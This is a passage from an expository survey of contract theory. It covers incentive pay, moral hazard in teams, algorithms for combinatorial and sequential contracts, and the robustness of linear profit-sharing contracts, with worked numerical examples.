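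In both studies, more money brought more effort once there was some payment for results. Their results differ on the step from no payment to a tiny one, and the difference in tasks is a plausible explanation. A student may want to do well on a test of intelligence, and a teenager may want to help a charity. Pressing keys gives people few such reasons to try, so a small payment has little other motivation to displace.

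Gneezy and Rustichini similarly suggest that any payment for results makes people see the task as a commercial deal and judge the price. Most people who take on small tasks online already see those tasks as commercial deals. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe this as people inferring the purpose of the activity from the payment rule. A student paid a flat 60 shekels may assume that the money covers his best effort. If he is offered a tenth of a shekel more per answer, he may conclude that the 60 shekels were only for turning up and that effort is worth very little.

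Bénabou and Tirole showed in 2003 that a fully rational agent can react in a similar way. In their model, the employer knows more than the worker about how pleasant the task is. The worker may then take a bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant, because an employer would have less need to offer one for a pleasant task.

People who enjoy their work may still need incentives. Lazear and Oyer point out that even an enthusiast eventually reaches an hour of work he would rather not do, though that hour may be worth a great deal to his employer.

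The experiments in Israel challenge the assumption, used in calculating the minimum payment, that the agent's costs stay fixed when the payments change. If the offer itself changes how much he wants to do the task, a cost measured without pay does not reliably predict what he will do for a small payment. The same problem affects the small bonus that a principal can use to break ties in her favour. The bonus is reasonable when the agent already works for money, but riskier when it would be his first payment.

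### Estimating what effort costs

A principal can estimate an agent's cost of effort from how the agent responds to pay, as Shearer did for the planters. He assumed that the cost of planting rises as a power of the number of trees, and estimated that power from the data. He found that, on the same ground, a 10 per cent higher piece rate would lead a planter to plant between 6 and 7 per cent more trees. This implies a power of about 2.5, so the cost rises slightly faster than the squared cost in the earlier examples. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few planters, and the true response could easily be 50 per cent smaller or larger.

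By these estimates, the effort of an average day cost a planter about $93 at piece rates and $58 at fixed wages. He earned $231 at piece rates and $217 at fixed wages, so he received $14 more for work that cost him about $35 more. The firm therefore paid more than it needed to on fixed-wage days. Shearer calculated that a permanent wage of about $200 would have produced the same effort. At that wage, each tree would cost the firm 19.1 cents, compared with 18.6 cents at piece rates. A 20 per cent gain in productivity therefore saves less than 3 per cent in labour costs, because the firm has to pay for the extra effort.

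Misra and Nair (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, used the same approach to change a real contract. They studied an American contact lens maker whose salespeople had quotas and a ceiling on commission. The salespeople's effort each month depended on how close they were to their quotas, and Misra and Nair used this variation to estimate the salespeople's disutility of effort. They then calculated how the salespeople would behave under other schemes and recommended one without quotas. The company adopted a plan along these lines, and its revenue rose. Other changes in the market may have contributed, because the comparison is between periods rather than randomly chosen groups.

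Georgiadis and Powell (2022) showed in *A/B Contracts* that, under certain conditions, a principal can find the best small improvement to her current contract by testing one alternative, without estimating the whole cost curve. She does need to know how the agent values money.

Suppose an agent currently gets low, middle and high results with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. When the principal adds 10 to the payment for a high result, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.4 and 0.34. She learns that extra effort turns some low results into high ones and leaves middle results as common as before. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can then predict the effect of payment changes she hasn't tried.

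| Change in the payments | Extra incentive, compared with the test | Average cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 for a high result (tested) | the same | 3.4 |
| Add 10 for a middle or high result | the same | 7.4 |
| Add 5 for a high result, subtract 5 for a low one | the same | 0.4 |

All three changes increase the gap between what the agent earns from high and low results by 10, so they should produce the same extra effort. The last is by far the cheapest, provided that the agent still accepts the contract. The argument holds only if every small change in pay moves the results in the same direction, differing only in how far. It fails if the agent can respond to one bonus by working faster and to another by working more carefully. Georgiadis and Powell tried their method on the data from DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, which included enough payment schemes to compare predictions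 with what people did.

These methods measure what people do for actual pay. Questionnaires like those in the Moscow surveys cost less and can cover wages that no employer has offered, but they cannot detect the effect found in Haifa.

The tests support the incentive constraint better than the participation constraint. People who work for money respond to differences in reward, often including details of the pay scheme that their employer overlooked. The participation constraint needs an allowance for fairness, at least when there is a substantial gain to divide, because some agents would rather get nothing than accept a lopsided share. Where people already do a task without performance pay, the principal should test a small payment before relying on it.

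## Several agents and many possible actions: computing contracts since 2003

Grossman and Hart's method finds the best contract for one agent who chooses from a short list of actions. When several people produce one result, the principal may be unable to tell who caused a shortfall. There may also be too many possible teams, or ways to combine tasks, for any computer to check one by one. Economists had already studied the first problem in 1982, in teams with no principal.

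### A team that shares everything it produces

Suppose two partners each produce 10 per unit of effort, and an effort of *a* costs a partner *a*². They gain most if each chooses an effort of 5, which produces 100 at a total cost of 50. If they split the output equally, however, each receives only 5 of the 10 that another unit of their effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 2.5. Together they gain 37.5 instead of 50.

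Holmström, in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), proved that no rule for dividing the whole output leads to the efficient effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the steps of the proof, which covers rules with sudden jumps as well as smooth ones. In the example, a partner who cuts his effort from 5 to 4.9 saves 0.99 and lowers output from 100 to 99. His pay must fall by at least 0.99 to deter him. Nobody can tell which partner slacked, so the other's pay must also fall by at least 0.99. The two payments must fall by at least 1.98 in total, but the output they divide falls by only 1.

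The partners can solve this problem by agreeing to give up money if output falls short. Suppose each gets 50 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. An effort of 5 then leaves a partner with 25, and any lower effort leaves him with at most zero. But if output reached only 99, the partners would be tempted to share it anyway. Holmström saw this as a reason to have a principal, who keeps what the partners give up.

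But the principal now gains if the partners fail. At an output of 99 she keeps 99 instead of nothing, so she could pay one partner 60 to slack a little. There is also a second equilibrium in which neither partner works, because a partner working alone would need an effort of 10, at a cost of 100, to earn his 50.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that withholding pay does not always restore efficient effort when the partners are risk-averse. He also studied a "massacre" contract, which divides the whole output but punishes all but one partner after a poor result. If a lottery picks the partner who is spared, the partners lose no money as a group, but each faces a gamble that a risk-averse person would work hard to avoid. This contract reaches the first best in more cases than any other that divides the whole output.

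### Covering each agent's cost whatever the others do

Agents may fail to coordinate even when the principal sees each agent's action and knows whom to pay. Suppose two workers move furniture. Working costs each of them 4 if the other works too, and 10 if he works alone. If the principal pays each worker 4 for working, both working is an equilibrium. But both staying at home is also an equilibrium, because a worker who worked alone would lose 6. Paying each worker slightly more than 10 would rule out this second equilibrium, at a total cost of just over 20.

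Novikov and Tsvetkov (2001), in *Decomposition of the Game of Agents in Problems of Incentive*, found a cheaper way. Let *y*<sub>*i*</sub>* be the action the principal wants from agent *i*, and let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be his cost, which may depend on everyone's actions. She pays him

- *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>*, *y*<sub>−*i*</sub>) + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> if he takes that action, where *y*<sub>−*i*</sub> is what the others actually did and *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is a small bonus;
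- nothing otherwise.

In the example, a worker who turns up gets 4 plus the bonus if the other does too, and 10 plus the bonus if he is alone. Either way he gains the bonus, so he turns up whatever he expects the other to do. Both therefore turn up, and the principal pays 8 to cover their costs plus two small bonuses. She never pays the 10.

Novikov reports that Goubko later showed this scheme also withstands collusion, even if the agents can pay each other. The scheme requires the principal to know how each agent's cost depends on what the others do. If she sees only the joint result, she can find the cheapest way to produce it and pay each agent the cost of his part whenever the result is achieved. As with the two partners, there may then be another equilibrium in which nobody works.

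### Promises that nobody calls in

The unpaid 10 illustrates a more general possibility. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz 2011, first presented in 2003) considers an outsider who wants to influence a game between other people. She cannot change its rules or fine anyone, but the players believe her promises to pay. She assumes only that no player uses a *dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better.

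In their example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. Either server runs at half speed if both users choose it. User 1's payoff is listed first.

| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two users to choose different servers. She promises to pay user 1 10 if both choose the fast server, and to pay user 2 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now better for user 1 whatever user 2 does, and the slow server is better for user 2 whatever user 1 does. They therefore choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

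To induce a particular outcome, she must pay each player only what he could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest total cost of inducing an outcome *z* is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> [*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*)],

where *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is player *i*'s payoff, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is any strategy open to him and *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> is what the others do in *z*. Getting both users onto the fast server would cost 2, because each could gain 1 by leaving it. Getting both onto the slow one would cost 8. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by deviating alone, so the outsider can induce any equilibrium for free. All her promises then concern outcomes that will not occur.

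The leader must be able to see the players' actions, and the players must believe she would pay the 10. She can also fail when a player has private information. Suppose a player chooses between U and D, and only he knows whether D is worth 7 more to him or U is worth 1 more. If she wants U in the first case and D in the second, she must promise at least 7 more for U than for D and also at least 1 more for D than for U, which is impossible.

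When many outcomes would satisfy the leader, she also has to find the cheapest one to aim for. Monderer and Tennenholtz argued that this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of problems with no known fast method. Other researchers still treated the two-player case as open in 2011. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) proved in *Game Implementation* that the problem is NP-hard even with two players.

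### Bonuses for a shared result

If the principal sees only whether a joint project succeeds, she can pay each agent a bonus for success. As with a single agent, the smallest bonus that makes him work is his cost divided by the amount his work adds to the chance of success, but this amount now depends on who else works. Let *f*(*S*) be the chance of success when the agents in team *S* work. Agent *i*, with cost *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, then needs a bonus of

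*b*<sub>*i*</sub> = *c*<sub>*i*</sub> / [*f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)],

where the bracket is his marginal contribution to the chance of success. As Dütting and colleagues point out, an agent whose work matters less needs a larger bonus, because he is more tempted to rely on the others.

Suppose working costs each of two agents 1, and the project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. If one agent works, the other raises the chance of success by 1/2 by working too, so a bonus of 2 to each for success is enough to support an equilibrium in which both work. But if one agent expects the other to slack, working raises the chance of success by only 1/4. This is worth 0.5 to him and costs him 1, so there is also an equilibrium in which both slack.

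Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) studies bonuses under which the only equilibrium is for everyone to work. In the example, the principal can raise one agent's bonus to 4. Working is then worth at least its cost to him even if the other agent slacks, and a tiny addition makes him strictly prefer to work. The other agent, who can count on him to work, still needs only 2. The total rises from 4 to 6, and one of two identical agents earns twice as much as the other. Equal bonuses would have to be 4 each, because with anything less, it remains an equilibrium for both to slack.

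The gap grows quickly with team size. If ten agents work on a project and each one who shirks halves the chance of success, the bonuses are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024.

The principal should give the larger bonus to the agent with the lower cost. If one agent has a cost of 0.99 instead of 1, this costs her 3.96 + 2 = 5.96, whereas giving him the smaller bonus would cost her 4 + 1.98 = 5.98. A 1 per cent difference in cost thus nearly doubles his bonus. In the working-paper version, *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), Winter concluded more generally that negligible differences between agents can lead to large differences in pay.

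This problem arises because each agent's work is worth more when the others work too. If each additional worker adds less than the one before, an agent's work adds more when others slack. So a bonus that makes him work when everyone else works also makes him work when they don't, and the second equilibrium disappears.

### Which agents to hire

With such diminishing contributions, hiring another agent makes the existing ones more expensive. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one agent finds a solution, and success is worth 100 to the principal. Each agent she hires finds a solution with probability 0.2, independently of the others, at a cost of 1.

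| Workers hired | Chance of success | Bonus for each | Total bonuses | Principal keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 6.3 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 7.8 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 59% | 9.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 12.2 | 61.0 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 74% | 15.3 | 91.6 | 6.2 |

The principal hires only three people because she can't see who worked. If she could, she would hire 14, because the fourteenth still adds 1.1 to the project's expected value.

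When the workers differ, she must also decide which ones to hire. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan introduced this problem in 2006 under the name *combinatorial agency*, and Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, surveys the work that followed. If a success is worth 1, the principal looks for the team *S* with the largest profit,

[1 − Σ<sub>*i* in *S*</sub> *b*<sub>*i*</sub>] × *f*(*S*).

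Fifty candidates can form more than a million billion teams, so the principal cannot try them all. The problem is NP-hard even when success chances are *additive*, meaning that each agent adds a fixed amount *f*<sub>*i*</sub> regardless of who else works. To see why, suppose the contributions of all the candidates add up to 1 and each agent's cost is *f*<sub>*i*</sub>². His bonus is then *f*<sub>*i*</sub>²/*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, so a team with a total contribution of *X* brings a profit of (1 − *X*)*X*. This profit is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only at *X* = 1/2. Finding out whether a profit of 1/4 is possible therefore requires finding out whether some of the contributions add up to exactly 1/2, which is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

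In the additive case, the principal can still get as close to the best profit as she likes. Feldman describes a method that rounds each contribution down to a multiple of some small number, which limits the number of possible totals. For each total, a computer finds the team with the smallest sum of bonuses by considering the agents one at a time, then picks the most profitable total. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the precision she asks for.

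The principal's most profitable team may require unequal pay. Suppose a success is worth 100, and two agents with costs of 1 and 9 each add 30 percentage points to its chance. To hire both, the principal offers bonuses of 3.3 and 30 for a success and keeps 40 on average. If she had to offer equal bonuses, she would do best to hire only the cheaper agent and keep 29. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) studies how such rules affect the principal. Feldman reports that, when agents' contributions are additive or diminishing, the ratio of her profit without an equal-pay rule to her profit with one may grow with the number of agents *n*, but only as fast as ln *n*/ln ln *n*. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) extends the question to agents who can each combine several actions.

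### A team that is good enough

When contributions are not additive, even listing every team's chance of success is impractical, so researchers count how many queries an algorithm needs. A *value query* returns one team's chance of success. A *demand query* takes a price for each agent and returns the team with the largest chance of success minus its total price.

In 2023, Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim found a fast algorithm for the case of diminishing contributions. It guarantees the principal at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit, however many agents there are. The algorithm compares the best single agent with a team it builds in three steps. Let *f** be the best team's chance of success. This value isn't given to the algorithm, but trying a range of values gives a close enough estimate.

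1. Give each agent a price of ½√(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>*f**).
2. Find the team with the largest chance of success minus its total price. Each member adds at least his price, because otherwise the team would be better without him. Its chance of success is at least half of *f**.
3. Remove members until the chance of success falls to a small fraction of *f**.

Step 3 makes the team affordable. Let *F* be the team's chance of success and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> what agent *i* adds to it. Removing members lowers *F*, but what the remaining members add can only rise. At some point *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is at least √(2*c*<sub>*i*</sub>*F*) for every remaining member. Each bonus is then

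*c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*m*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>/(2*F*).

With diminishing contributions, the *m*<sub>*i*</sub> add up to at most *F*, so the bonuses add up to at most 1/2, and the principal keeps at least half of what the team earns. The table above shows the same effect, since cutting the team from six to three lowers the chance of success by a third but raises the profit sixfold.

In Feldman's sketch of the proof, the team earns the principal at least 1/128 of *f**. This guarantee is very weak for any particular project, though the algorithm may do much better. The bound is of theoretical interest because the fraction does not shrink as the number of agents grows.

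Fast algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the best profit. Dütting and colleagues report a 2025 proof that, with diminishing contributions, getting within a certain fixed factor of the best profit takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if the algorithm can ask both kinds of query. The proof hides a group of about a fifth of the agents who are cheaper to motivate together, and a query about almost any other team reveals nothing about who is in the group. If agents make each other more productive, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

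### One agent who can combine tasks

A single agent can cause similar difficulties if he is free to do any combination of tasks. With 20 tasks, he has more than a million possible actions. The linear program for inducing one action has more than a million constraints, and the principal would have to solve one such program for each action.

If the project can only succeed or fail, the leader chooses only one number, the bonus for success. As the bonus rises, the agent switches from one combination of tasks to another at certain *critical values*. She should always set the bonus at one of these values, since paying more without changing his behaviour only costs her money. In an example from Feldman, scaled here so that a success is worth 100, three tasks cost 1.25, 3.75 and 12.5, and tasks 1 and 2 partly duplicate each other.

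| Bonus at which he switches | Tasks he then does | Chance of success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 23.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 45 |
| 25 | 1 and 2 | 55% | 41.25 |
| 50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 80% | 40 |

The best bonus is 10. As the bonus rises, the agent takes up task 1, drops it for task 2, and then returns to it, so three tasks give four critical values.

A computer can find the critical values without listing every combination. It starts with a low bonus and a high one. If the agent would respond to both the same way, no critical value lies between them. Otherwise, the computer calculates the bonus at which he would be indifferent between the two responses, checks what he would do there, and repeats the procedure on each side.

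This is fast only if there are few critical values. Dütting and co-authors proved in 2021 that there are few when the tasks are *gross substitutes*, which roughly means that they can replace one another but never depend on one another. Each time a higher bonus changes the agent's choice, he then either adds a task or exchanges one for a more expensive one. If the tasks are ranked from 1 for the cheapest to *n* for the most expensive, the sum of the ranks of those he does rises by at least 1 with each change and cannot exceed *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With 20 tasks, there are therefore at most 210 bonuses to check.

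Tasks that reinforce each other are even easier to handle. Raising the bonus can only make the agent add tasks, so the bonus has at most *n* critical values. But mutually reinforcing work is among the hardest cases for teams, because each member considers only his own bonus, whereas a single agent takes into account how his tasks help each other.

With diminishing returns in general, the agent can go through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of actions as the bonus rises. An algorithm limited to value queries then cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit in polynomial time, unless NP-hard problems turn out to be easy. An algorithm that can also use demand queries can get within any chosen percentage of the best profit, but a result published in 2026 shows that finding the exact optimum still requires exponentially many of them. A demand query amounts to asking what the agent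 would do at a given bonus, so the main obstacle to a nearly optimal contract is predicting his best response. The agent faces the same calculation and may not best-respond if he cannot solve it.

### Trying one thing after another

The agent may also choose his tasks one by one and stop when he is satisfied, as a recruiter does when interviewing candidates. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024), in *Sequential Contracts*, assume that the agent bears the cost of every attempt but is paid only for the result he submits. His decision is then a search problem that Martin Weitzman solved in 1978 for independent attempts.

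For each attempt, the agent works out a *reservation value*, the payment already in hand at which the attempt would be just worth its cost. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of a result that pays 10. Its reservation value *v* satisfies 0.2(10 − *v*) = 1, so *v* = 5. An attempt that costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of a result that pays 4 has a reservation value of 2. The agent makes the attempt with the higher value first, and the other only if that one fails.

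Changing the contract changes these values, and so the order of the attempts. Ezra and colleagues showed that if the attempts are independent and there are only a few possible results, there are few enough orders to consider that an algorithm can find the best contract in polynomial time. If one attempt's failure makes another's more or less likely, finding a contract within any fixed factor of the best is NP-hard, even when the project can only succeed or fail.

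A long list of possible results also makes the linear program large. In the earlier case of a salesman with 20 products, it has only a few constraints but more than a million unknown payments. *The Complexity of Contracts* shows that with a fixed number of actions, a fast algorithm can match the best profit if the agent will accept an action slightly worse for him than his best one. It also shows that if the number of actions can grow as well, even getting within a fixed factor of the best profit is NP-hard.

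### Several agents with several tasks each

When each of several agents can combine tasks, lowering one agent's bonus can make another work less, and one contract may have several equilibria with very different profits. In 2025, Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim found a fast algorithm for the case of diminishing contributions, using value and demand queries. In every equilibrium of the contract it produces, the principal still gets at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit.

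The algorithm first looks for a set of tasks and bonuses under which no agent would gain by dropping some of his tasks. This condition is easier to satisfy than equilibrium, because an agent may still want to take on different tasks. The principal then pays slightly more than double those bonuses. In any equilibrium of the new contract, the chance of success is at least half what it would be with the original set of tasks.

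The proof compares the original tasks with what the agents do in an equilibrium of the new contract. Under the original bonuses, each agent's tasks were worth at least their cost to him. With the bonuses doubled, a task is worth doing even if it adds only half as much to the chance of success, so if an agent still leaves out his original tasks, they must now add less than half of what they added before. Summed over all the agents, the missing tasks could add at most half of the original chance of success, so the tasks the agents are already doing must provide at least the other half.

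The leader may not have enough money to double the bonuses. With a limit on total bonuses, a fast algorithm can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit if each agent either works or slacks. Feldman reports that if each agent can combine tasks with diminishing returns, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction, even with demand queries. If the tasks are gross substitutes, a fast algorithm can again guarantee a fixed fraction.

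## Why paying a fixed share works well: results from 1987 to 2026

In the earlier example with six possible results, the best contract pays 3.93 for a result worth 5 but only 2.04 for one worth 5.1. Few employers would pay a salesman this way, and many pay a fixed percentage of sales instead. Similarly, many landowners split the harvest evenly with their tenants. Such contracts are *linear*, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of the result's value, sometimes with a fixed sum added or subtracted.

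The pay rule of the 1970s does not explain why linear contracts are so common. Under that rule, pay depends on the likelihood ratio, so it is linear only if the ratio happens to have the right shape. Holmström points out in his Nobel lecture that this can hardly be true of every job with a piece rate.

### An agent who watches the result build up

Mirrlees's rare and very harsh penalties work because the agent chooses his effort only once, so the principal can tailor infinitely many payments to a single decision. But a real salesman sees his sales add up and adjusts his effort as he goes.

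Suppose a salesman can make at most one sale a week for two weeks. Working costs him 1 a week and raises the chance of a sale from 0.4 to 0.8. If he gets a bonus only for selling in both weeks, he stops working after a first week without a sale. If he gets it for selling in at least one week, he stops after selling in the first. A payment of 2.5 per sale makes him willing to work in both weeks, whatever happens in the first.

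Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied an agent who either makes a sale or doesn't in each of many periods. He chooses his effort in each period knowing everything that has happened so far. The principal pays him at the end and may base the payment on the whole record, including the order of the sales. Two assumptions keep the periods alike. The cost of effort is monetary, and the agent's utility is exponential, so his attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much he has already earned.

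Past sales then have no effect on how the agent responds to a bonus, so the best contract offers the same bonus for a sale in every period. Total pay over the whole term is a fixed sum plus a constant amount per sale. The result carries over to continuous time, where effort sets the average speed at which a randomly fluctuating total grows. The agent keeps his effort constant, and the final total equals his effort plus normally distributed noise. This is the same distribution as in Mirrlees's example, but under the best contract pay is now a straight-line function of the final total.

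### The best share

The remaining question is how large the share should be. Let the result be *x* = *e* + noise, where *e* is effort and the noise has variance *s*. The agent is paid *αx* + *β*, and effort costs him *c*(*e*). With exponential utility and normal noise, an uncertain income is worth its average minus half its variance times *r*, a measure of risk aversion. The variance of his pay is *α*²*s*, so the contract is worth

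- *αe* + *β* − *c*(*e*) − ½*rα*²*s* to the agent;
- (1 − *α*)*e* − *β* to the principal.

The agent increases his effort until one more unit costs him what it earns him, so *c*′(*e*) = *α*. The fixed sum *β* only moves money between the two parties. The best share therefore maximizes the total,

*e* − *c*(*e*) − ½*rα*²*s*.

When the share rises slightly, effort rises by 1/*c*″ times as much, where *c*″ is the curvature of the cost of effort. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 − *c*′(*e*) = 1 − *α* to the total. The higher share also raises the cost of risk, at the rate *rαs*. The two effects balance when (1 − *α*)/*c*″ = *rαs*, which gives

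*α* = 1/(1 + *rc*″*s*).

Suppose effort costs *e*²/2, so that *c*″ = 1, and let *r* and *s* also equal 1. The best share is then ½, and the agent's effort is ½. His effort and the risk he bears each cost him ⅛, which leaves a total surplus of ¼. If the principal could see his effort, she would pay a fixed wage for an effort of 1, and the total surplus would be ½. The table shows how these results change with the noise.

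| Variance of the noise | Best share | Effort | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The share should also be smaller if the agent is more risk-averse, or if *c*″ is large, since a large *c*″ means he responds little to a higher share. The formula is popular partly because it is easy to use, and Holmstrom and Milgrom built their later analysis of several tasks on it. But it depends on the model's special assumptions. If the agent became more willing to take risks as he grew richer, for example, the best bonus for a sale would generally depend on his earlier sales.

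### Actions the principal does not know about

Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular because they work in many different circumstances. They doubted that a model in which the principal can assign a probability to every possibility would ever show this properly. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) responded with a model in which the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but has no idea what other actions the agent may have or how likely they are. She judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could leave her. Both parties are risk-neutral, and limited liability applies.

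A fixed share gives her a guarantee even then. Suppose she pays the agent a third of the result, and she knows of an action that would leave him with 400 on average after his cost. He will take an unknown action only if it also leaves him with at least 400, so his average pay must be at least 400. She keeps twice what she pays him, so she gets at least 800 on average. In general, if the agent's share is *α* and the best action she knows of leaves him with *u*, she gets at least *u*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

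Carroll's theorem is that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. Carroll (2021) gives a simplified proof in *Contract Theory*, and the three-action example of Dütting and colleagues can illustrate it. The possible results are worth 0, 1 and 7. Action 2 costs 1 and is worth 4 on average, while action 3 costs 2 and is worth 6 on average. The optimal contract pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for the others.

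1. Find what the agent can count on. The known actions leave him with 0.5 under this contract, so any action he takes must pay him at least 0.5 on average.
2. Find the worst such action for the principal. It costs him nothing and leads to the top result one time in six and to a result worth 0 otherwise. He is paid 0.5, and she keeps 4/6, or about 0.67.
3. Plot the payment for each result against the result's worth. The average outcome of any action, known or unknown, lies somewhere in the triangle between the three points. The worst case lies on its upper edge, the straight line from (0, 0) to (7, 3).
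4. Use that line as a new contract, which pays 3/7 of every result. It never pays less than the old contract, so the agent can count on at least as much as before.
5. On the line, the principal always keeps 4/3 of what she pays. Her guarantee is therefore at least 4/3 × 0.5 = 0.67, the same as before. In fact the known actions now leave the agent with 0.71, so her guarantee rises to 0.95.

With other contracts, the line in step 3 may start above zero and so include a fixed payment. The principal can drop that payment without changing the agent's choice. The principal can therefore replace any contract that has a positive guarantee with a share that guarantees at least as much.

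The best share also has a simple formula. For one known action with expected worth *R* and cost *c*, paying the agent a share *α* guarantees the principal (1 − *α*)(*R* − *c*/*α*). This guarantee is largest at *α* = √(*c*/*R*), where it equals (√*R* − √*c*)² (Peng and Tang, 2024, *Optimal Robust Contract Design*). If the principal knows several actions, she sets the share using the one that gives the largest guarantee. In the example this is action 3, with a share of about 0.58.

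| Contract | Principal keeps if there are no unknown actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for the top result only | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 3/7 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| Share of 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The table also shows problems with taking the model literally. A principal who raises the share from 0.5 to 0.58 gains 0.07 in the worst case but loses 0.46 if the agent has only the known actions. The worst case is odd because it requires the agent to have an effortless action that produces 2.54 on average, just enough to tempt him away from action 3. The model also assumes that the principal knows some actions exactly and nothing about the rest. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Carroll values the theorem less as a literal description than as a precise statement of why linear contracts are robust. He also showed that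 the reasoning still holds when the principal knows something about the costs of unknown actions, or when the agent has to be persuaded to accept the contract.

An older result, published by Hurwicz and Shapiro in 1978, makes less pessimistic assumptions. They considered an agent whose cost is quadratic with an unknown parameter, and compared the principal's profit with the first best. In the earlier example of visible work, where *y* units cost the agent *ry*², giving him half the income earns the principal half of the first best whatever *r* is. Their analysis supports this even split, and Holmström cites it as a possible explanation of sharecropping.

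Carroll's principal can also improve her guarantee by choosing the share at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, proved that the best random contract always gives the agent some fixed share, and that the gain over a single share can be arbitrarily large. In the three-action example, drawing the share from the right distribution between 0 and 0.70 raises the guarantee from 1.07 to 1.83. But if there are no unknown actions, she still expects only 1.83, compared with 2.54 under the single share. She gains from randomizing only if the agent's possible actions don't depend on which share she draws. Kambhampati and colleagues also list related models in which the contract with the best guarantee isn't linear, so the theorem does not extend to every kind of ignorance.

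### What a share costs when the principal knows everything

A principal who knows all the actions can calculate how much she loses by paying a fixed share. In the three-action example, a share of *α* leaves the agent with 0 from action 1, 4*α* − 1 from action 2 and 6*α* − 2 from action 3. Plotted against *α*, the agent's payoff from each action is a straight line that starts at minus the action's cost and has a slope equal to its expected worth. The agent picks the action whose line is highest at the share offered.

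| Share | Agent's action | Agent's payoff | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Just below 1/2 | 2 | almost 1 | just over 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

As the share rises, the agent moves to actions that cost more, are worth more and create a larger total gain. The principal's best share is always one at which he switches actions, as with the bonus for an agent who combines tasks. A share slightly above the best one costs her little, but one slightly below it may cost her a lot, which matters if she has to find the best share by trial and error. In this example, a fixed share lets her keep at most 3, whereas the optimal contract leaves her 3.5, as Dütting and colleagues note.

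*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that with *n* actions, the best linear contract always earns the principal at least 1/*n* of the first best, and so at least 1/*n* of what any contract could earn her. At the share where the agent switches to a more productive action, he is indifferent between the two actions, so the whole increase in the total gain goes to the principal. The increase therefore can't exceed her profit at that share, or her profit at the best share. With a share of 1, the agent would choose the action with the largest total gain, which is the first best. He gets from the first action to that one in at most *n* steps, so the first best is at most *n* times her profit at the best share.

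The bound is tight, as the following example shows. Each action leads to its own outcome with certainty, and from one action to the next, the value grows tenfold while the total gain grows by only 0.9.

| Action | Worth | Cost | Total gain | Share at which he switches to it | Principal keeps at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
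| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

No fixed share earns the principal more than 1. But she could keep 3.7 by paying 996.3 for a result worth 1,000 and nothing for any other result. If worth grew a hundredfold at each step instead, she would keep 3.97. With still larger steps, the ratio of what she keeps under this contract to what she earns from the best fixed share approaches 4, the number of actions.

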